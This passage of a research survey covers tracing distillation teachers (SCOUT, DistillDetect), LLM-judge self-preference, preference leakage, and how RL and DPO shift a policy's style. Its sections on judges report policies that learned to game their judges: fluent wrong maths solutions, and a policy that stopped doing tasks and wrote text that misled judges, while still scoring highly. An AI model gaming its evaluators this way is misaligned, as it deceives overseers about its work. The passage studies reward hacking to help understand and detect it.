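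That is a good result, since wrongly naming a teacher is usually the worse error. But the result also depended on the filter. When the filter dropped 25% of the patterns, SCOUT accepted a wrong teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students. The threshold is also less reliable for an unfamiliar teacher. When the team set it without any students of the teacher in question, correct decisions to accept or abstain in mathematics fell from 74 to 58 out of 76.

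Answer length does not fully explain these results. It identified only some of the teachers, while SCOUT identified all three. Sampling temperature also had little effect. When the team generated GPT-OSS's training answers at three temperatures, the resulting students' similarity to GPT-OSS varied less than a tenth as much as it did among students of different teachers. The teachers' patterns remained detectable even after the team removed the formatting marks.

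### Following a signature through later training

When the teacher is known, the scores can also track how the student's style changes during training. Jang and colleagues define the margin toward the teacher T as the average of the student's scores for all the other candidates, minus its score for T. With only A and B in the pool, the invented student would have a margin of 2.4 toward B. Averaging keeps the margin from depending on whichever other candidate comes second. If the margin rises from one version of a model to another, the model's style has moved toward T relative to the rest of the pool.

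The team computed the margin for thirteen public training histories, in which developers had released a model at several stages. The teachers were DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview, GLM-4.6 and Mixtral. In every history, the margin rose when the model trained on a set that included the teacher's text. It remained above its original level after each later stage, most of which used preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The later training didn't generally raise the margin further. Of the twelve R1 descendants in the first experiment, seven had a higher margin than their distilled parent on one set of mathematics prompts, and three did on the other.

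A style that a model picks up from text can persist through a lot of later training on rewards, so it is easy to mistake for the influence of a later judge. Olmo 3 Think is among the thirteen histories, with R1 as its teacher. Its judge for general chat, Qwen3 32B, was not in the candidate pool, so these margins can't show whether the scores moved the model toward Qwen. The experiments validate SCOUT on models that trained on another model's text, but they don't establish how well it would detect an influence that came only through verdicts.

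### Using an earlier version of the student

A different way to allow for candidates that are close to everyone is to compare the student with its own past. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take an earlier version of the student and measure how much more probable each candidate's answers have become. For a candidate A, the score of their method, DistillDetect, is

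score(A) = L(earlier version, A's answers) − L(student, A's answers)

where L is the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when a model finds the text easy to predict.

Suppose A's answers have an L of 1.2 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, while B's have 0.8 and 0.7. B's answers are still easier for the student to predict, but L fell more for A's (0.3 compared with 0.1), so A is the likelier teacher. B's text may be easy for any model to predict, and subtracting one L from the other removes that advantage.

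Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students, with the same three teachers that Jang's team used later. One method chose the candidate whose answers were most probable under the student. It identified the teacher for 29% of Llama's students and none of the others, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Embedding similarity identified the teacher for all of Llama's students, 17% of Qwen's and none of GPT-OSS's. DistillDetect identified it for all 19 students. In a further test with one small model, DistillDetect could identify each teacher after the student had trained on 32 answers.

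The method also identified R1 as the teacher of seven public models when it had R1's reasoning, the long working the model writes before its final answer. With only the final answers, it failed for all seven. This is a serious drawback for closed models, many of which don't reveal their full reasoning.

Jang's team ran DistillDetect and the part-of-speech classifier from Wadhwa's team on the twelve R1 descendants. The table shows how many descendants each method traced to R1 on each set of prompts.

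| Method | Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | Maths (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SCOUT without centring or scaling | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, compared with the model before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, compared with the distilled parent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

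DistillDetect did as well as SCOUT on mathematics but much worse on conversation, even with the right earlier version. The last row shows its results with the wrong one, the distilled parent. That parent had already learned from R1, so comparing the descendant with it measures only the effect of later training. This comparison is unsuitable for finding the original teacher, but it would be the right one for studying a judge used in the later training, since the distilled parent is then the starting model.

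Outsiders often lack the access needed for such a comparison. DistillDetect requires the earlier version of the model and the probabilities that both versions assign to a text. The developer of a policy has all of this, but someone studying a commercial chat model may have only its answers.

### Relatives, erased sources and forgeries

SCOUT's result depends on which models are in the candidate pool. Jang's team took seven models trained on R1's text, and with the original ten candidates SCOUT traced all seven to R1. They then retested each model with the other six added to the pool, and SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. Raw distance, the part-of-speech classifier and two language models used as detectors each picked R1 for only one as well. DistillDetect, which could also compare each model with its version from before distillation, still picked R1 for six.

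Part of the problem is that R1's students write like one another. Calibration can make this worse, because adding a candidate's relatives to the pool changes the pool average. In the invented example, suppose B's average of 0.45 came from three other models, and a close relative of B joins them at a distance of 0.15. The average falls to 0.375. Even if the standard deviation stayed at 0.05, the student's score for B would go from −2.0 to −0.5, although neither the student nor B had changed. Leaving all relatives out of the pool avoids this, but an apparent match with B could then be a match with one of its relatives.

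Centring and scaling also apply the same correction for a given candidate to every student. They can adjust for a candidate that is close to all the students, but generally not for one that is unusually close to a particular student, perhaps because the two share a base model.

Later fine-tuning can hide a student's original teacher. The team took 18 students that had learned from one teacher and trained them further on 800 answers from another, once with each of the two alternatives. After 10% of this second round, or about 80 answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 of the 36 cases, and after 25%, it did so in all 36. In a separate set of 18 cases, the team removed the new teacher from the candidate pool to test whether SCOUT would then pick the original. By the end of the second round, SCOUT ranked the original first in only six cases, the number expected from guessing among the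 three remaining candidates.

In the thirteen histories, a teacher's signature remained detectable after long stretches of reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, but training on a few hundred answers by another model replaced it. Those answers gave the student a new style to reproduce token by token, while the rewards in most of the histories were for solving problems. An abstention means only that the student's current answers don't point clearly to any candidate, so a model that SCOUT fails to detect may still have been a teacher earlier.

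The mathematical bound on telling two models apart by their answers also applies to telling apart two possible training histories of one model. Comparing answers therefore can't distinguish histories that would lead to the same answers.

A matching style doesn't prove where a text came from. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberate rewriting can lead classifiers to attribute one model's text to another.

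## What a judge prefers and how it writes

The similarity measures described so far compare a policy with its judge's own prose. On the verdict route, however, training pushes the policy toward whatever the judge rewards. Anyone who expects the policy to end up resembling the judge is relying on an argument like this:

1. The judge favours features of its own writing.
2. Training makes the features that the judge favours more common in the policy's answers.
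3. So the policy comes to write more like the judge.

The second premise mostly describes how the training methods work. The first is a claim about judges, and it has two versions. A judge may rate its own text higher than it rates other models' text, or higher than other judges rate it. If every judge gave its highest marks to prose like GPT-4's, a policy would drift toward GPT-4 whether it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts or Llama's, so the drift would not be an imprint of the particular judge.

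### Judges marking their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, a model's favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or people, from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell which texts are its own. The argument about style depends only on self-preference, since a judge could favour its own kind of prose without being able to recognise it as its own.

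However, a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their real quality. According to the survey of earlier work in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), rewriting both answers in a comparison into the same style cut the self-preference measured this way by a third to a half. This is fairly direct evidence that style accounts for part of the preference.

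A judge may also vote for its own bad answers out of confusion, since a judge that got a question wrong may also be poor at comparing other answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a judge would vote for its own answer when that answer was the worse one. As a baseline, they repeated the vote with another model's inferior answer in its place. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with 54% probability, 20 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test. Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers with 31% probability, 5 points less than for other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline.

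In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose a given one both times in 43% of pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%, so it usually passed over its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. The matching depends on two models' scores, and a judge that marks itself down may see faults that those two missed.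 Even so, the first premise doesn't hold for judges in general.

This design compares one judge's votes on different models' answers, so it is relevant to drift. To find what is peculiar to a judge, different judges have to compare the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of open models in *Who Judges Matters*. No judge saw its own answers, but it did see answers from other models in its family. The table shows the share of votes that each family's answers received, with half a vote to each side when a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

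| Answers by | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better under its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the effect remained after the team controlled for answer length and human ratings of quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, made a similar comparison using human labels and six control judges, and also found that judges favored related models in most cases.

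The figures for Yi show how an imprint could occur without drift. The Yi judge voted for Yi's answers more often than the other judges did, but still just under half the time, so it didn't prefer them to their rivals. Training on its verdicts might produce a policy that writes more like Yi than a policy trained on another judge's verdicts, but no more like Yi than the starting model did.

Other data suggest that judges' shared taste is much stronger than any preference for their own text. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. After allowing for such general effects, a model's extra preference for its own descriptions averaged 1.9 percentage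 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin, who owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, declares a commercial interest. But if the pattern holds for newer judges, a policy that learns from one judge's taste would have learned much of the same from another's.

Self-preference also doesn't have to involve style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges predict whether programs had passed tests with known results. When a program had failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict that it had passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. A plausible reason is that a model that misreads a problem while writing a program misreads it again while checking, and this kind of error would teach a policy nothing about prose. On medical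 conversations, GPT-5 was 1.5 times as likely to overrate its own answers as other models' answers, while Llama 4 Maverick was 0.7 times as likely.

### Preferences inherited from a base model

Reward models provide another kind of evidence for the first premise. Developers usually make them by retraining a language model, so researchers can test whether the scores reflect what the original model would have written.

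Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They summarised the results using a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "ability") or with communion (such as "love" and "friends"). When they asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Across 54 versions of the question, the differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier study had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same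 preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model gave its top score to "Love".

The underlying language models differ in the same way in the words they are likely to write. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma did the same for communion words, both before and after their training as assistants. To compare the models across the whole vocabulary, the team treated the difference between them as a reward:

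r(answer) = log P(answer under Llama) − log P(answer under Gemma)

This is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The team weighted the reward by the answer's average probability under the two models, so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. With this weighting, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

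Further training on preferences reduces these leanings but may not remove them. The team trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With one collection of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another collection, it took about 100,000 preferences to bring them close together, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. An outside team's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed from each other after more than 630,000 preferences.

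These experiments show that a scorer's preferences and its base model's choice of words can come from the same source. But they tested one-word answers about values, not layout, sentence structure or habitual phrases, and they measured the reward models' scores rather than the writing of policies trained on them. A general model acting as judge hasn't been retrained as a reward model, so it might keep more of its original leanings, but this is a guess.

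### Likelihoods and verdicts

The match between a judge's preferences and its prose also depends on how the judge scores text. If it scores a text by likelihood, the probability that the judge would have written that text itself, then the first premise is true by construction, because the judge gives the highest scores to the phrases it is most likely to use.

Even so, the policy may not end up writing as the judge does. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the text's probability under the judge, the formula becomes

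P(new policy) ∝ P(starting model) × P(judge)^w

where w is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Suppose the starting model opens 20% of its answers with "Certainly" and the rest with "Yes", while the judge would use "Certainly" 60% of the time. With w = 1, the policy's rate rises to 27%. With w = 6, it rises to 74%, well above the judge's own rate. A strong enough reward produces a caricature of the judge.

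At the extreme, likelihood favours very predictable, useless text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tested this with simple programs that generate artificially predictable text. One program achieved the second-best perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better) on a collection of web text, but came last when the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra compared samples in pairs. Three of the four language-model judges ranked all the artificial text below every trained model's output.

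Most judges used in training give verdicts of this second kind, even when the software reads their verdicts as probabilities. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked judges whether a solution was correct and based the reward on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A judge can give "Yes" a high probability even if it would not have written the solution itself.

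In practice, what a judge prefers has some connection to how it writes. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the average token in text by a judge's relatives was about twice as probable under that judge as in other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the votes, because a judge may find a text predictable and also value it for another reason. A general measure of similarity between embeddings didn't predict the votes. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. This accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences,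 so a judge could easily reward writing unlike its own.

### Winning without resembling the judge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. But a judge can be sensitive to style without favouring its own. For example, judges often reward length even when the extra words add nothing. A judge that simply prefers the longer of two answers will keep rewarding longer answers even after the policy writes more than the judge itself would. The same could happen with headings or a confident tone.

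A policy can also move away from its judge in content. Wang trained small Qwen models with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using judges that didn't see the correct answers. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the judge, the judge went from accepting 68% of the smallest policy's answers to new problems to accepting all of them, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. The judge could solve about 60% of the problems, so the policy's accuracy had moved much further from the judge's. The policy had learned to write fluent wrong solutions. Its prose may have become more like the judge's, but Wang didn't measure this.

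Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grade a large set of answers, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict the grades. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, reasoned in writing first. The team used both kinds as judges in GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b grade the resulting policies. Most policies eventually received nearly the highest possible score from their own judge. The grades from gpt-oss-120b fell late in training for policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but kept rising for those trained with reasoning judges, especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps.

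The team read more than 100 answers by a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained under a reasoning judge and found that, despite the rise, the policy had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled judges about the quality of its answers. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the policy scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Liu's team didn't measure how similar these answers were to the judges' own writing, but a capable model doesn't normally answer an ordinary request this way. The policy had evidently learned to score well with its judge without writing as the judge would. The choice of judge still mattered, since policies trained with reasoning judges behaved differently from those trained with non-reasoning judges. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rated the answers highly, so the weakness they exploited wasn't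 limited to one judge.

### Preference for a name

Some self-preference depends on what a model takes its name to be, not on how it writes. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of two AI models. On its public website, GPT-4o made pairings that favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, without its usual system prompt, it did so only 53% of the time. That figure rose to 94% when the researchers added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The preference could even follow the name of an invented model, Kingo.

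Pairing words with names is very different from judging prose, but labels can also influence a judge's scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged 4.9, and those attributed to another language model averaged 4.5, regardless of their true source.

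Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the team adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the models were choosing ready-made sentences, so the selections didn't reflect their own prose styles. The result is consistent with judges responding to familiar wording, but doesn't prove that they do.

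A judge used in training normally sees unsigned answers, so a preference for its own name would have little effect unless an answer mentions its author. The judge might instead recognise its own style and favour the text for that reason, but this recognition is easily disrupted. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers. Experiments with names and labels therefore show self-preference in a broad sense, but add little support for the claim that judges reward their own prose.

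### A terse judge that rewards long answers

Comparing a policy's prose with its judge's can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge usually answers questions in about 80 words but prefers longer answers when it compares them. The starting model averages 150 words, and after training on this judge's verdicts, the policy averages 300. Training the same starting model under another judge, which prefers short answers, produces a policy that averages 100.

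The terse judge has had a large effect on its policy, which writes three times as much as the other judge's policy. But the difference in length between the policy and its judge has grown from 70 words to 220. If the candidate pool includes a model that typically writes 300 words, the policy's margin toward that model may rise, even though that model had no part in the training. The other policy is now within 20 words of the terse judge, so an investigator who guessed from length which policy the terse judge had trained would choose the wrong one.

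Real judges can favour another model's writing. In the data that Żatuchin re-analysed, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, and chose its own over human ones at most 76% of the time. A policy trained on GPT-3.5's choices might therefore drift toward GPT-4's style, if it could write that way.

Looking at many features at once may not solve the problem. The terse judge might also favour some of its own stock phrases, and the policy would then move toward the judge in vocabulary while moving away in length. These changes may cancel out in a single similarity score. An investigator could still find the imprint by measuring the judge's preferences directly, using pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length. The investigator would then check whether the policy had changed in the direction that this judge favours more than other judges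 do.

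## Inheriting style from a judge's text and from its verdicts

Many judges also write part of the training data, and a policy can learn their style by imitating that text. A policy's shift in the direction its judge favours may therefore not come from the judge's verdicts.

### Two routes and a mixed case

The text route applies whenever training raises the probability of words that the judge or a related model wrote. Those words may come from a fine-tuning set, the preferred half of a DPO pair, or the judge's rewrite of someone else's answer. The verdict route, strictly defined, requires that the training data contain no such text. Every answer comes from the policy or from models unrelated to the judge, and the judge supplies only choices or scores. The definition also excludes text from related models because their style is hard to distinguish from the judge's.

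In the mixed case, which is common, the judge labels a pool of answers that includes some written by the judge itself or by a related model. For example, UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, has four answers per prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 was one of those models and also rated the answers.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example. In each round of training, the policy wrote five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 6 along with its own answer. The team paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower, and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO. They accepted a one-point gap when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.

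Replacing every verdict with a coin toss would affect the three cases differently. A fine-tuning set written by the judge would not change. Where the judge supplies only verdicts, its influence would disappear. In the mixed case, GPT-4o's text would still be in the pairs, but it would be rejected as often as preferred, so the pushes toward and away from its style would largely cancel. The policy moves toward GPT-4o's prose only if GPT-4o's answers are preferred more often than they are rejected.

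### Training on the judge's text

Sun and colleagues ran two fine-tuning experiments that show how strongly a model can take on the style of text it is trained on. In the first, they trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. A classifier could tell the two models apart with 96.5% accuracy before this training and 59.8% after it, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy before training means that the models' answers then overlapped by at most 7%. If the later classifier was close to the best possible, the overlap afterward was about 80%.

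The paper doesn't explain where the 96.5% comes from. Elsewhere it gives 98.3% for the same two base models and 99.9% for their assistant versions, but the drop is large whichever baseline is right. A more serious concern is that both models were also learning to answer questions instead of continuing a text, which would have made them more alike no matter who wrote the dialogues.

The second experiment avoids that problem. Sun's team trained two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, to answer prompts from UltraChat, using the Llama assistant's answers for one and the Gemma assistant's for the other. A classifier could still tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, almost as easily as it could tell apart the Llama and Gemma assistants themselves. Chance differences in training can't explain this, because they left the fine-tuned copies in the experiment by Suzuki's team barely distinguishable.

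In these experiments, the text a model trained on affected its recognisable style more than the model it started from. Neither experiment measured how close the trained models were to ChatGPT, Llama or Gemma, but SCOUT largely addresses this by tracing students to their teachers. It also found that a teacher's signature could persist through later training on rewards. Any study of verdicts therefore has to account for text from the judge that the model trained on at every earlier stage.

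### What verdicts alone can do

The usual penalty for leaving the starting model allows an exact calculation of what a judge's scores would ideally do to a policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the penalty as a price that the policy pays for making answers likely that the starting model considered unlikely. Write P₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives an answer y, P(y) for the policy's probability and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

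average reward − β × Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P₀(y)]

The sum over all possible answers is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the policy is identical to the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few steps. If the policy gives slightly more probability to an answer y, the objective changes at the rate

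r(y) − β (log [P(y) / P₀(y)] + 1)

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so any gain for one answer is a loss for others. If the rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. At the optimum, the rate must therefore be the same for all answers. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for P(y) gives

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

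where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same result by showing that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL from this one, so there is only one best policy.

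DPO has the same target policy. It assumes that the first answer's reward minus the second's equals the log odds that the first is preferred.

Suppose the starting model uses a certain phrase in 20% of its answers. The judge prefers an answer with the phrase to one without it 60% of the time, and nothing else affects its choice. The odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the phrase adds log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the reward. The odds that an answer contains the phrase start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(0.41/β), which is the same as 1.5 raised to the power 1/β:

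β = 1: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a share of about 27%

β = 0.1: 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, a share of about 94%

Tsai and colleagues used a β of 0.1, so that value is not extreme. With a weak enough penalty, a slight preference can turn an occasional phrase into one that appears in almost every response. The 60% here is the judge's preference for a phrase it may never use itself, whereas in the earlier "Certainly" example it was how often the judge used the word.

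The ideal policy changes only the proportion of answers that contain the phrase, but other habits associated with the phrase can change as a result. Suppose half of the starting model's answers with the phrase also have headings, compared with a tenth of the rest. Headings then appear in 18% of its answers. When the phrase reaches 94%, headings reach 47%, although they don't affect the judge's verdicts. The phrase and headings already tended to appear together in the starting model's answers, so training on a judge's verdicts can change a policy a good deal in ways that reflect its own earlier style.

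How far the phrase spreads also depends on how the software turns verdicts into rewards. The theory behind the method that Tsai and colleagues studied defines the reward as an answer's chance of beating a random answer by the current policy. In the example, that chance is 58% for answers with the phrase and 48% for those without it, so the rewards differ by only 0.10. With β = 0.1, the phrase's share then rises to about 40% instead of 94%. If a judge scores answers out of 10 instead of out of 1, the same β restrains the policy only a tenth as much, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

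Repeated rounds also weaken the penalty. Tsai's team ran three rounds and, in each, measured the distance from the policy at the start of that round, not from the original model. In the ideal case with β = 1 and the first definition of the reward, each round would multiply the odds of the phrase by 1.5, and three rounds would take it from 20% to 46%.

### Features the starting model never produces

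If P₀(y) is zero, the formula makes P(y) zero too, however high the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks in which each answer either succeeds or fails. Giving any probability to an answer the starting model never produces would make the KL infinite, so if the starting model never succeeds on a prompt, the best policy is the starting model itself. The same is true if it always succeeds, because all its answers then get the same reward. Verdicts can therefore select a stylistic habit only if some of the starting model's answers have it and others don't.

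A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so few features are impossible, but extreme rarity has much the same effect as impossibility. If one answer in a million contains the phrase, the factor of about 58 from the example (with β = 0.1) raises its frequency only to about one in 17,000. The judge would also have few chances to reward the phrase, since with 64 answers to each prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it would appear about once in 15,600 prompts.

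Real training may give a policy some of the judge's habits that it didn't already have, even though the formula seems to rule this out. The formula treats the probability of each answer as if training could set it separately, but a neural network computes all of them from the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Rewarding headings in answers about cooking may lead the policy to use headings in answers about history, even if it had never used them there. It might also make related habits, such as bold type, more likely before any answer containing them has earned a reward. Researchers have reported traits passing between models through data that show no visible sign of them, but this doesn't establish whether verdicts alone can carry such traits.

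Gradual change helps as well. A policy that almost never writes ten bullet points may sometimes write four. Once rewards have made four common, the policy will write six more often, and the judge can then reward six.

Tsai and colleagues warn that the practical method only approximates the ideal update and doesn't inherit its guarantees. In their run with Mistral 7B, the average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365, then 7,506, although conciseness was among the qualities GPT-4o was supposed to assess. This growth shouldn't all be attributed to GPT-4o's verdicts, because earlier research had found that DPO's way of contrasting two answers can itself lengthen a model's output, and GPT-4o's own answers were in the training pairs.

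### When the judge's own answers are in the pool

In the mixed case, a judge can pass on its own style without favouring it. Suppose a judge chooses between answers only on correctness. The pool contains its own answers, of which 90% are correct, and another model's, of which 50% are. The judge writes "it's worth noting" in 80% of its answers and the other model does so in 10%, whether or not the answers are correct. In the pairs where only one answer is correct, the judge's own answer wins 90% of the time. The phrase therefore appears in 73% of the preferred answers and 17% of the rejected ones, so DPO will make it more common.

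The same thing can happen with no judge at all. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs in which a larger model always writes the preferred answer and a smaller one always writes the rejected one, the method that the Olmo 3 team used. They proved that the accuracy with which a single feature predicts the preferred answer is

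1/2 + |p − q| / 2

where p is the share of the larger model's answers with the feature and q is the share of the smaller model's. If the larger model uses headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the preferred answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this figure, because the same two models write all of them.

The effect is large in real data. When the answers came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models behind Olmo 3 Think's pairs, the preferred answer was longer 81% of the time, with a median difference of 524 characters. In the original version of the same dataset, where many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them, the preferred answer was longer 55% of the time, with a median difference of 64 characters. Curci's team also used a classifier to identify the preferred answers to school mathematics problems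 from formatting marks alone. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

Mixing many authors weakens these shortcuts, because the model with a given habit doesn't always win. But Curci and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts remain if the stronger models in the pool tend to share a habit. The judge in the example above has this problem.

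*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the preferred answers affects DPO most, while the quality of the rejected ones may matter relatively little. The study was about quality, but if style works similarly, a judge's prose would have much more influence as the preferred answer than as the rejected one.

When Tsai's team left GPT-4o's answers out of the pool, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with the full method. Those answers may have taught the policy to write better or to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly, and the win rate can't distinguish the two because GPT-4o was also the judge in that evaluation. In other runs, Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer during training, and the policy kept 62% of its gain. These runs might have helped to separate the effect of GPT-4o's text from that of its verdicts,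 but the team hadn't recorded which model wrote the extra answer in the pool.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the best-known comparison of the two routes. The title refers to a judge's bias toward models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote training data by answering the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and later judged the results. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave three "students" per base model. They chose base versions so that the students wouldn't already have learned from another assistant's text. The judges then compared the students' answers in pairs on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

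The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is. On AlpacaEval, for example, the Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the student of Gemini in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. The average of these two win rates is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% higher than that. The student of Gemini won 63.2% of comparisons under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so its win rate under its own teacher is 16.9% higher than its average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

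This score measures the judges' favour without comparing the students' prose with the judges'. It would be zero if both judges preferred GPT-4o's student equally, so it leaves out any taste they share. It also can't show which of the two judges is biased. To find out, the team had three people compare answers to 100 questions, and concluded that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

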